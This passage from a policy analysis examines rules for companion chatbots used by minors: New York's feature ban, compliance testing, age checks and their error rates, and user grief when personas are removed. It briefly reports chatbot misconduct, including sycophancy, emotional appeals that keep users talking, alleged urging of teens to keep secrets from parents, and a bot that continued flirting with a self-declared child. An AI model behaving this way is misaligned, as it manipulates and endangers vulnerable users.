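|---|---|---|
| (a) Being human, alive or emotional | Emotional language made "Jamie" seem more human and raised sympathy. Adolescents rated a chatbot that wrote "I care" as emotionally closer. | Tested in adolescents, within a wider style |
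| (b) Relationship with the user | The same adolescents read promises such as "I've got your back". A warmer style increased attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. | Tested in adolescents, within a wider style |
| (c) Opinions and emotional appeals | Appeals kept people chatting after a goodbye. The trials did not isolate opinions. | Appeals tested in adults only, opinions untested |
| (d) Flattery | Sycophancy made people feel more in the right and less willing to repair a relationship. | Tested in adults only |
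| (e) Unprompted talk about emotions | Emotional topics increased reliance, but the researchers set the topics. | Untested |
| (f) Memory | Two trials found little or no effect on attachment. | Tested in adults only |
| (g) Deception about being a machine | A label had no detectable effect, but the chatbot in that trial never claimed to be human. | Untested |
| (h) Features added by regulation | The attorney general has not yet named any. | Untested |
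| (j) Secrecy and isolation | Lawsuits allege it. | Untested |
| (k) Engagement above safety | None of the trials varied this. | Untested |

The grade for clauses (a) and (b) is generous because it rests on the study by Kim and colleagues, whose participants only read transcripts. No clause has support from a trial in which teenagers used a chatbot with and without the banned feature.

Arizona's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from telling their parents, the authorities or friends what they have shared with it, according to Gioino. A state doesn't need an experiment to justify stopping a chatbot from doing this or from telling a child it is human. Evidence matters more for clauses that also forbid something useful, and most of all for the memory limit, which has the weakest results of the clauses researchers have tested.

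Flattery has the strongest evidence, so New York's best-supported persona clause concerns a behaviour that needs no persona.

### How a regulator could test compliance

An inspector can't check compliance with most of these clauses from an app's settings. One method for checking it comes from *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the 2025 paper by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues that counted first-person pronouns in four models. The researchers coded 14 behaviours, including claims to have a body or personal history, expressions of emotion, and relationship building through empathy and validation.

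A language model played the user in five-turn conversations. The scenarios ranged from friendship and life coaching to career advice and general planning. Other language models judged which behaviours appeared in each reply. Most of the behaviours first appeared after several turns, so an inspector who checked only the reply to a single question would miss much of what the law forbids.

The researchers also checked whether their counts matched what people perceive. They had 1,101 people talk to a chatbot that showed the behaviours either often or rarely, and people found it more humanlike when it showed them often. This supports using the counts to measure how human a chatbot is likely to seem, but it doesn't show that a chatbot with a high count makes users more attached or harms them.

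A regulator could adapt this method to New York's law fairly easily. Because the restricted version is the default, inspectors could open accounts without completing an age check and wouldn't need to pose as minors. They would still want simulated users who write like teenagers, about topics such as exams or a quarrel with a friend. The codes for emotions, a body and a personal history closely match clause (a), and the codes for relationship building partly match clauses (b) and (d). But the original method also counts empathy, which New York allows in a direct response to the user, so a high total wouldn't prove a violation.

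Other clauses need different tests. To test for emotional appeals, inspectors could end each conversation with a goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues did. To test memory, they could mention an invented illness, open a new session the next day and see whether the chatbot brings it up. But Brinsa points out that the law doesn't define a session, so it is unclear when a new one begins.

Automated judges would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies break a clause, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the lawful replies. It would correctly flag 90 replies and wrongly flag 495, so only about 15% of the flagged replies would be violations. A person would have to read every flagged reply before the state accused a company.

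Even if inspectors ran 3,000 separate conversations and found no claim to have feelings, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A chatbot that has 200,000 conversations a day with New York teenagers might then make the claim in as many as 200 of them. Whether this matters legally depends on the meaning of the phrase "at any point" in the law's definition of an unsafe feature. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, has said it is unclear whether a single unexpected output makes a company liable. A regulation that set a maximum rate for each behaviour would suit both the technology and the test better.

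### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Critics most often complain that the terms are vague. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which makes it hard to tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her organisation's example, which Brinsa repeats, is a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". This could be encouragement or flattery, and the chatbot is arguably also claiming a human emotion.

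Legislators left the details to the attorney general, who can write regulations to carry out the law. This is reasonable if she writes them early, because technology changes faster than statutes. Without them, companies have to guess what the law requires. Legislators could also have written tighter definitions themselves. A California State Assembly analysis of a companion chatbot bill defines "sycophantic" as having the primary purpose of validating what a user wants, which would not cover a tutor that praises a correct answer because it is correct. However, a regulator would then have to prove that purpose.

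A second group of objections concerns which products the law covers. CCIA warned that the definition includes AI tutors, language apps and research tools. The Business Council argued that if companies withdrew such tools, students from poorer households would lose the most, since they may use them in place of a private tutor. Both were commenting on earlier versions of the law. The signed version has a research exemption, but it resolves these objections only for tools that can't discuss anything else.

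Supporters reply that a law limited to companion chatbots would miss most of the problem. Common Sense Media's fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* argues that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companions, and that general-purpose chatbots can cause the same harms. It adds that students who start with schoolwork and move on to personal topics are more likely to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. Pew's figures on ChatGPT support the claim about usage. The claim about students is plausible, but the fact sheet cites no study for it.

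The supporters have the better argument about how far the law reaches. It doesn't stop a chatbot from explaining fractions, and a tutoring chatbot loses little if it can't claim to be fond of a pupil. The memory clause is the exception. If a pupil's trouble with fractions counts as a matter "personal to the user", the chatbot would have to identify the problem again in every session. In a more serious example from the Future of Privacy Forum, also in Brinsa's article, a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a candy bar the next. The law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her. Legislators could fix this with an exception for safety information.

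The Business Council also wanted a defence for chatbots that clearly disclose that they are AI. That would undo much of the law, because a company could keep a chatbot that says "I missed you" as long as it added a label. Most users of openly labelled chatbots already know they are talking to an AI, and they can become attached anyway.

A free speech challenge may be the most serious legal threat to New York's law. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. New York has somewhat better evidence, since researchers have run randomised experiments on several of the features. But those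 experiments mostly involved adults, and they didn't show that attachment harms minors.

The sponsors present the law as a rule about unsafe products, and its text refers to "design features" throughout, but it defines most of them by what the chatbot writes. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the federal judge declined to hold that it was, and the case settled before a higher court could rule. The clause against deceiving minors is probably the most likely to survive a free-speech challenge, because states have long been able to punish misleading commercial claims. The ban on personal opinions looks much more vulnerable, especially since it also applies to adults who haven't proved their age.

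The last objection is that teenagers will lose warmth that does them good. Most of the adolescents in the study by Kim and colleagues preferred the warmer chatbot, which they rated as more likeable and emotionally closer. Supporters of the law also say that chatbots can help. In Gonzalez's announcement, the NAACP's New York State Conference called them potentially "powerful learning supports" that need clear boundaries. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, a patient advocacy group, said that some tools help when people use them responsibly.

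The signed text allows a chatbot to respond directly to feelings that a user describes, so "That sounds like a miserable afternoon" should be a lawful reply to a girl who has described a bad afternoon. But companies facing penalties of $25,000 per violation may train their chatbots to avoid emotional subjects altogether, including with teenagers who have nobody else to tell. The attorney general could reduce that risk by publishing examples of supportive replies that her office considers lawful.

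## Age checks and bans for under-18s

A rule that keeps minors out of a product depends entirely on age checks. New York's feature ban also depends partly on them, because the law lets a company offer the banned features to users it has verified as adults. Companies have four main ways to establish a user's age, and the only one that is accurate for users close to 18 also intrudes most on their privacy.

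### Four ways to establish age

With self-declaration, the user enters a birth date and the software checks whether they are old enough. The company learns only that date, and a 15-year-old can pass by entering an earlier year, so the check's accuracy depends on how many minors tell the truth. Character.AI's terms set a minimum age of 13, or 16 in Europe, as Blake and colleagues note, but this stops only people who admit to being younger.

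A chatbot may not change its behaviour when a user says they are a child. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a Character.AI chatbot, modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, that kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), a report on an official Australian trial, describes how face estimation works. The user provides a selfie or a live image, and a model trained on faces of known age estimates the person's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. The software compares the estimate with a threshold, tells the company whether the user passed, and should then delete the image. Most of the vendors in the trial said they kept no images, and two could do the analysis on the user's own device. But some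 age-check providers were building tools that would let regulators or police retrace a person's checks, according to Biometric Update's *Private effective age verification is possible*, and those tools need stored data. Minors can try to get round face estimation by using an older friend's face or feeding a fake video to the camera.

Predicting age from behaviour doesn't require a photo or anything else from the user. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists as signals the general topics people talk about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use their account and how long they have had it. The company therefore has to draw conclusions from private conversations. Prediction is hardest close to 18, because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same class may ask about the same homework at the same hour. A minor who wants to avoid detection could use a parent's account, or open a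 new one with an adult's birth date and avoid mentioning school.

Document checks compare a verified birth date with today's date, as the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C* explains. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and often takes a selfie for the software to match to the document's photo. If the document is genuine and belongs to the user, the check can tell someone who turned 18 today from someone who turns 18 tomorrow. It is the least private of the four methods, because the document shows a full name, a birth date and a face. Persona, the outside company that OpenAI uses, deletes the document and selfie within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an age prediction. The easiest way for a teenager to get around the check is probably to have an adult complete it and hand over the account.

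### How accurate face estimates are near 18

A company that uses the exact legal age as its cutoff for face estimation will make many mistakes. The Australian trial tested software from six providers at a threshold of 16. The software accepted 73% of 15-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds and 25% of children under 13. If the estimates had been centred on people's true ages, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed, so the software seems to have overestimated younger teenagers' ages. These figures leave out two providers whose systems did consistently worse.

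The same software wrongly rejected 14% of 16-year-olds and 9% of 17-year-olds. The trial report's text gives lower figures, 8.5% and 2.6%, but these nearly match the results in its table for people a year older, so they were probably taken from the wrong rows.

The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* describes age assurance technology as effective. This claim is defensible only if companies use a buffer around the age limit, as the trial report recommends. For an age limit of 18, a service might admit anyone who looks at least 21, turn away anyone who looks under 15, and ask everyone in between for another proof of age.

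The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests a wider buffer called Challenge-25, in which anyone who looks under 25 has to prove their age in another way. The table shows the share of people at each age whom three companies' software judged to be 25 or older. The figures come from *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), with results updated to August 2025, and are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth.

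| Actual age | Regula | Yoti | Unissey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 3.9% | 12.8% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 8.7% | 25.2% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 24.2% | 42.4% |

Regula's software stopped nearly all the 17-year-olds, but it also stopped 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds, who would have to show a document or accept the version for minors. It would stop about 13% of adults aged 18 to 71 if each age were weighted equally, but that average understates the share for a chatbot with many users in their early twenties. A threshold of 28 would let through 0.5% of 17-year-olds and 3% of 20-year-olds.

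Error rates also differ between groups. Regula's software passed about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and almost no 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. In most systems NIST tested, girls were more likely than boys to pass as adults, so a company that relied on this technology would protect girls less well than boys.

Regula's age estimates for people aged 18 to 24 were off by an average of 2.2 years on photos taken in immigration offices, compared with 5.9 years for the weakest system. Regula's average error rose to 2.6 years on webcam photos taken at the border, which are closer to what a teenager would take in a bedroom. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises or make-up, so deliberate evasion would add to these errors. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and gaps between groups had shrunk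 among the newest systems by May 2026.

### Why so many flagged users are adults

When a company predicts age from behaviour, it does so for all its users, so even a low error rate affects many people. Take a hypothetical chatbot with 1,000,000 users, 10% of them minors. If its classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it misses 10,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults.

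| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

The classifier correctly identifies 95% of adults, but a third of the users it flags as minors are adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. If only 2% of a million users were minors, it would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three in four flagged users would be adults.

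The company could catch more minors by acting on weaker evidence. If it then caught 95% of minors and flagged 10% of adults, it would miss 5,000 minors instead of 10,000, but wrongly flag 90,000 adults instead of 45,000. Which is better depends on what happens to flagged users. Adults who are wrongly flagged have less reason to complain if they lose romantic role play for a day than if they lose the whole product.

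Adults wrongly flagged as minors can usually appeal with a selfie or a document. Some will refuse. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who objected to giving more personal details to correct a mistake they hadn't made. Minors can appeal too. If half of the 90,000 flagged minors tried a selfie check and it wrongly passed 5% of them, 2,250 would get the adult version back.

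### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited these conversations to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit further. The company said it was also introducing an age-assurance system and building a version for minors, who could use it to make videos, stories and streams with the characters. It was facing several lawsuits at the time, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots from seven companies affected children.

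The change therefore closed only open-ended chat, but that was the function most people came for. Teenagers like those in the Discord study by Blake and colleagues, many of whom were writing stories or playing games, lost those conversations along with the romantic and emotional ones. A ban on open-ended chat applies equally to a boy who is solving a mystery with a detective character and one who talks to nobody else.

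Critics focused on the age check. Megan Garcia, who had sued the company over her son's death, called it "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families, told Nolan that the company had also not explained how it would protect privacy or support teenagers who suddenly lost access.

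Meta announced controls that would let parents block their children from chatting with all AI characters or with particular ones. This lets each family decide, but it depends on parents knowing that the characters exist and on the child using an account the parent can control.

### OpenAI's age prediction and teen version

OpenAI lets minors use ChatGPT, but with safer settings that restrict graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. In *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), the company announced that it would estimate which accounts belonged to people under 18. It also applies the safer settings when it isn't confident about someone's age.

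ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August. Users who give an age from 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, enter it automatically, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The teen version also restricts persona features, with no romantic language and no implied feelings, according to Constantin's summary in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI has thus voluntarily adopted part of what New York's law requires, but only for users its system identifies as minors.

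An account's predicted age can change, so a user may be moved from the adult version to the teen version after months of use. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults who pass Persona's check return to the adult version, and OpenAI stops running age prediction on their accounts so that they aren't flagged again. If a minor passed Persona's check, age prediction would therefore no longer be running on the account to detect the mistake.

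OpenAI's age-check system at one point mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The same article says ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users under 18. If the error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would have had the adult version. The report appeared before the teen version launched, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the system, so the current rate may be lower. The share of adults the system mistakes for minors would be just as important to know, since a company can always miss fewer minors by classifying more adults as minors.

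Correctly identifying a user as a teenager helps only if the teen version is safer. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media published in October, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The teen version refused explicit sexual role play, as promised. But the testers received no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

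Common Sense Media also helped develop New York's law, so it is not a neutral judge of whether companies can regulate themselves. Still, whether an alert arrives is a matter of fact. A missing alert is more serious than an occasional overly friendly reply, because a parent who relies on alerts may check on a child less often.

### Proposals for legal bans

In the United States, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025 would ban AI companions for minors. It does not appear to have become law. Senator Ed Markey introduced a second bill, the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), in March, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It would leave chatbots available to minors but require a reminder every 30 minutes that the user is not talking to a human. It would also restrict memory to the current session, with a maximum period set by the Federal Trade Commission. The bill would ban push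 notifications, rewards for frequent use and the typing bubbles that make software look like a person composing a reply.

Markey's bill would apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, or when that knowledge is "fairly implied" by objective circumstances. A company that had predicted that an account belonged to a 15-year-old would find it hard to claim ignorance. But the standard could give companies a reason not to predict ages at all.

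A federal ban on AI companions for minors would probably face a free speech challenge. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* explains that federal courts have fully or partly blocked most state laws that restrict minors' social media accounts. Voluntary limits don't have this problem. Bloomberg Government quotes Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, as saying that the First Amendment encourages companies to make decisions like Character.AI's for themselves.

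The UK government announced a narrower ban in June 2026. It would bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role play, and require other chat apps to restrict "intimate functionalities", according to *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), an analysis by the law firm CMS. Teenagers could still use mainstream chatbots, which would have to verify that users were over 18 before enabling sexually explicit features. The minister responsible, Liz Kendall, said the UK would be the first country to impose such a ban. China's ban on offering minors virtual partners took effect about three weeks after the UK announcement.

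The word "primarily" is the weak point in the British plan. A company whose app has thousands of characters, a few hundred of them romantic, could argue that the app's main purpose is entertainment. CMS notes that critics also expect the ban to miss general companion apps, where users create their own characters and may come to depend on them. Ministers had not yet announced wider measures on chatbots and were still considering what to do about services such as therapy apps.

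British standards for AI products in schools already go further on persona features. They tell developers not to imply that a product has emotions or use phrases such as "You can trust me". A 14-year-old could therefore use a plain chatbot in class and a much warmer one outside school.

### Whether teenagers obey an age limit

Australia's social media law is the closest large test of a ban for minors. Since December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Companies that don't face penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Parents can't grant an exception, and the law doesn't punish the children.

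Researchers surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026 and found that about 27% of the banned 14- and 15-year-olds complied, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Most banned teenagers found the rules easy to get round. Most of those who stayed on the platforms did so for social reasons, such as having friends there. Those who complied found it harder to keep up with friends and were more bored. The sample is small, but if about 200 of the 507 were 14 or 15, the margin of error would be roughly six percentage points either way, which would still put compliance well below half.

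The researchers expect compliance to fall further unless enforcement changes. They asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to comply before they did too, and the average answer was about three quarters. A girl who would leave Instagram only if most of her class did has little reason to stay away when about a quarter have left. If she returns, the share falls, and someone with a slightly lower threshold may follow. The researchers estimate that compliance would stop falling at about 18%. Teenagers may not act as they say they would, but a further fall is plausible.

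The Australian government also commissioned an evaluation from Stanford's Social Media Lab, which surveyed more than 4,000 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, before the law took effect and three months after. The share of children with their own social media account clearly fell, to 42%, but children's use of social media hardly fell. Their offline activities did not change meaningfully, and their psychological wellbeing did not improve.

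The two studies measured different things, which helps explain why 58% of children in the Stanford sample had no account while only 27% of the banned teenagers in the other survey complied. A 14-year-old who watches YouTube without logging in has no account, which is all the law requires of the platform, but she is still using social media. The Stanford sample also includes 10-year-olds, many of whom probably had no account before the ban. The account figure shows whether companies acted, and they did remove 4.7 million accounts, but the use figures are needed to tell whether children's lives changed.

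Three months is a short time to expect mental health to improve. The first Stanford survey was also before the Australian summer holidays and the second was after them, which could hide or exaggerate a small change in use. Neither problem makes it likely that the law sharply reduced use in its first months.

### How far the Australian results apply to chatbots

The main reason Australian teenagers gave for staying on social media was that their friends were there. That reason is weaker for companion chatbots, because the conversations are private and a teenager who leaves Character.AI won't miss a party invitation, as she might if she left Instagram. Compliance with a chatbot ban could therefore be higher than 27%. However, a user who is attached to a particular character has a different reason to stay, which the Australian surveys didn't measure.

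Accounts also matter more on a companion app. Someone who watches YouTube without an account loses comments and a personalised feed but can still see the videos. Without an account, a companion app has nowhere to keep the character's memory of the user, so deleting accounts would remove much of what keeps people attached. By this reasoning, the fall in account ownership in Australia is more encouraging for chatbot rules than for social media rules.

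Chatbots are much easier to replace than social networks, because a new companion app is useful even if none of a teenager's friends have joined it. Australia's social media law names ten platforms, but a chatbot ban would have to cover hundreds of small apps, or general-purpose assistants that a teenager can ask to play a character. After Character.AI's announcement, according to CMS, several smaller developers set up services for the teenagers it had excluded and advertised them on social media. CMS describes such services as generally far less safe. A ban could leave teenagers worse off if it moves them from a large company with lawyers and a crisis procedure to one with neither.

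CMS's account shows that developers expected displaced teenagers to come, but not how many did. There seem to be no published figures on how minors' chatbot use changed after November 2025. Pew's survey of US teenagers ended on 9 October 2025, less than three weeks before the announcement, so repeating it would give a useful comparison. Device data like Aura's would be better, because teenagers may not admit to using an app that has banned them. Researchers could compare the same teenagers' time on Character.AI, rival companions and general-purpose assistants in the months before and after the change. If their total time stayed the same, the ban would mostly have shifted their use to other chatbots.

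Without such data, the 27% from Australia should not be used as a forecast for chatbots. The Australian experience is more useful for showing that the number of deleted accounts is a poor measure of success, because it does not show a regulator where the removed minors went.

### Who remains exposed

Age gating does not protect vulnerable adults, the group researchers have studied most. Adults became more attached to a warmer chatbot in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and the participants who ended up lonelier in the French trial were also adults. Jain made the same objection to Character.AI's change, telling Bloomberg Law that it "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", because adults are susceptible too.

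An age gate also doesn't help someone who has just become old enough to pass it. OpenAI moves a user's account out of the teen version when her verified birth date shows that she has turned 18. Her loneliness and habits haven't changed, but the chatbot may now claim to have feelings.

Minors whom the check misses get the adult version too, and a gate may encourage companies to make that version riskier. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* reports that OpenAI announced plans for more humanlike replies and for erotica for verified adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* reports that people inside the company warned that users of the planned "adult mode" could become emotionally dependent on it and that minors would probably get in. OpenAI has postponed the launch indefinitely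 but says it still intends to go ahead. If it does, the 10,000 minors misclassified as adults in the illustrative example above would have access to erotica as well as a chatbot that claims to miss them.

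## What happens when a chatbot persona is taken away

A feature ban changes a companion that some users are already attached to, and an age gate ends their access to it. Either can cause the kind of distress it is meant to prevent. A 15-year-old attached to a character may be better off a year after losing it, but she is probably worse off on the day it disappears. A regulator therefore needs to know how badly people react, how long the reaction lasts and whether a company can soften it.

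Laws are only one cause of these losses. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed, restricted or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship. Fifteen were due to safety concerns or outside rules, 11 to commercial or organisational problems, and five to ordinary product development (one case had two reasons). *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) treats the products' vulnerability to being discontinued as a harmful trait of the products themselves.

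### Replika in February 2023

In the best-studied case, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika on 3 February 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Replika's owner, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for all users worldwide, including adults. Companions that had gone along with flirting now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

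The researchers collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used language models to classify their tone.

| | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

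Negative posts rose from about 25% to 38% of the total. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it entirely. Users were also angry about money, since they mentioned refunds about five times as often as the mental health terms.

The researchers found that the daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in February 2023, but fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points after another Replika update in June 2023. The rise therefore can't be explained by the time of year or by the usual complaints about updates.

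The study shows that removing one feature can cause grief in some users even while the app keeps running. Its comparisons don't show how much a typical user's mental health changed, because only 3,784 people wrote the posts, while Replika had about 2.5 million active users. The study also didn't follow the same people over time, so part of the shift could come from upset users who had rarely posted before.

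### When a companion turns cold

De Freitas and colleagues think users grieved because they felt the original companion had gone. To test this, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some were told that the companion behaved as before, and others that it lost interest in deep conversation and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half the participants also read that they could return to the old version. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, on a scale up to 100.

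| | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

People who felt that the companion was no longer the same one expected to mourn more. The option to go back reduced expected mourning, but a cold companion with that option still caused far more of it than no change.

Improvements can have a similar effect. In another experiment with 302 users, expected mourning was 14 with no change, 21 after an update that improved the companion's understanding of language, and 40 when the improved companion could also be in love with over 600 other users at once.

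In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, a theoretical paper about robots, Ru (2026) proposes that people judge whether a companion is still the same by how it looks and sounds, how it usually behaves, and the history they share with it. De Freitas and colleagues found that users saw coldness as a bigger break in identity than the removal of facial expressions, so a rule against avatars would probably upset existing users less than a rule against warmth.

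The cold companion in these experiments is an exaggerated version of what New York's law requires for minors, which is that a chatbot that used to say "I missed you" must stop. A company can't soften that change by offering minors the old version, because the law forbids that version. But the participants were adults who imagined an update, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

### GPT-4o in August 2025

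People can also mourn a general-purpose assistant. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from the standard list of models. Namvarpour and colleagues recount that the company restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, including from users attached to its personality. OpenAI later retired the model.

Huiqian Lai's study of the #Keep4o campaign, which Do and colleagues summarise, found that some protesters relied on GPT-4o for tasks, while others saw it as an irreplaceable companion. Lai also found that people cared about being able to choose. Someone who had built a daily routine around the model could be furious about losing it without grieving.

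*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a user with "an entire AI family" in GPT-4o who expected the GPT-5 versions to have all the same memories but not to be "the same beings". Some users may therefore still feel a sense of loss even if a company transfers their stored history to a plainer model.

De Freitas (2026) reports in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that Replika's change led to more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of total loss than the switch to GPT-5 did. This is to be expected, since people choose Replika for a relationship and ChatGPT mostly for other things. After both events, signs of poor mental health and calls for the old version's return were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment partner. De Freitas interprets these reactions as evidence of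 separation distress and argues that companion use meets all four criteria for attachment. The review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues found the evidence insufficient, and grief after an update is relevant to only one of the four criteria.

### Reactions to 19 changes and closures

Do and colleagues looked for a general pattern in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments about 19 of their 30 cases. Software flagged signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thinking, and the researchers compared the 90 days before each change with the 14 days after it. They used three unrelated forums to adjust for wider trends.

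In an average case, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thinking by 11.5%. These increases are small. If 2% of posts had shown suicidal thinking beforehand, about 2.2% would afterward. The interval for suicidal thinking runs from a 1% fall in the odds to a 25% rise. Expressions of suicidal thinking increased more when a company had removed something that sustained the relationship, such as the character itself or romantic conversation, than when it had only changed the quality of replies.

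The average probably overstates the effect of a typical change. Do and colleagues included changes short of a complete loss of access only if there was a documented negative reaction, which leaves out changes that nobody minded. The software could also misclassify a post about a character's "death" as a post about the writer's own state of mind. Even so, a small rise in suicidal thinking across a large user base is a good reason to have crisis support ready on the day of a change.

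### China's closures in July 2026

The largest removal so far happened in China. On 15 July 2026, as the country's measures on humanlike chatbots took effect, its two most popular AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, closed the personas that users had built. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen 166 million. Most of these users probably never built a persona, but millions had. Tencent's Yuanbao had closed its personas on 30 June.

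Users got about ten days' notice. On the social platform Rednote, some mourned personas modelled on dead relatives or partners, which they had trained over years to speak in that person's voice. Others were angry about losing a companion they had come to see as a lover after two years of daily conversation. Some parents were relieved, because their small children had been using companions heavily. These reactions are compatible, since the parents were thinking of children and many of the mourners were describing their own relationships.

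The big companies closed the whole feature for everyone, although the measures didn't require them to remove every persona. The measures leave providers to judge what counts as sustained emotional interaction, and closing the feature was the safest course. The companies also chose to give users short notice. The government had issued the measures on 10 April, 96 days before they took effect, so a company could have warned users months earlier.

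ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app, so some people moved from a general assistant to an app built around personas. Maoxiang's protections for minors were weaker than they sounded. Its privacy policy said that it "may" require age verification, and its minor mode depended largely on users admitting they were underage or guardians switching it on. A child could also register with an adult's phone number or identity number. The minor mode kept only four personas: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a tutor in classical Chinese. Many smaller companion apps kept running.

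Qwen's users may have had a harder time. Park (2026), in *China Bans AI Companions for Minors as First-of-Kind Regulation Takes Effect*, reports that Qwen closed its personas on 10 July without offering a replacement, and that users complained on the social platform Weibo that they couldn't export their chats. Just Security gives 15 July as the closing date for both apps, so these details are uncertain.

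The accounts of mourning and relief come from social media posts. They show that both reactions occurred, but nobody seems to have counted how many users grieved, moved to Maoxiang or just stopped.

### What teenagers said about age restrictions

Some young users accept limits but object to losing everything at once. Several users discussed age restrictions in the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues classed as relevant to teenagers. One wanted sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. Another argued that many teenagers use the apps for comfort and creativity, and that restrictions aimed at sexual content shouldn't prevent those uses. A third said an app had helped them manage their mental health until it shut them out for being a minor. Users also asked for time to adjust and for alternatives.

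One user left a platform that had put them in a restricted mode and asked for a face scan to check their age, because they feared being hacked or identified. Another user described a chatbot that kept using sexual language after they said they were underage, so young users' accounts also support some restriction.

Some users also found workarounds when they lost access. One copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters, and another used an AI coding tool to build a replacement platform rather than wait for access to return. A third thought that a character recreated on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion.

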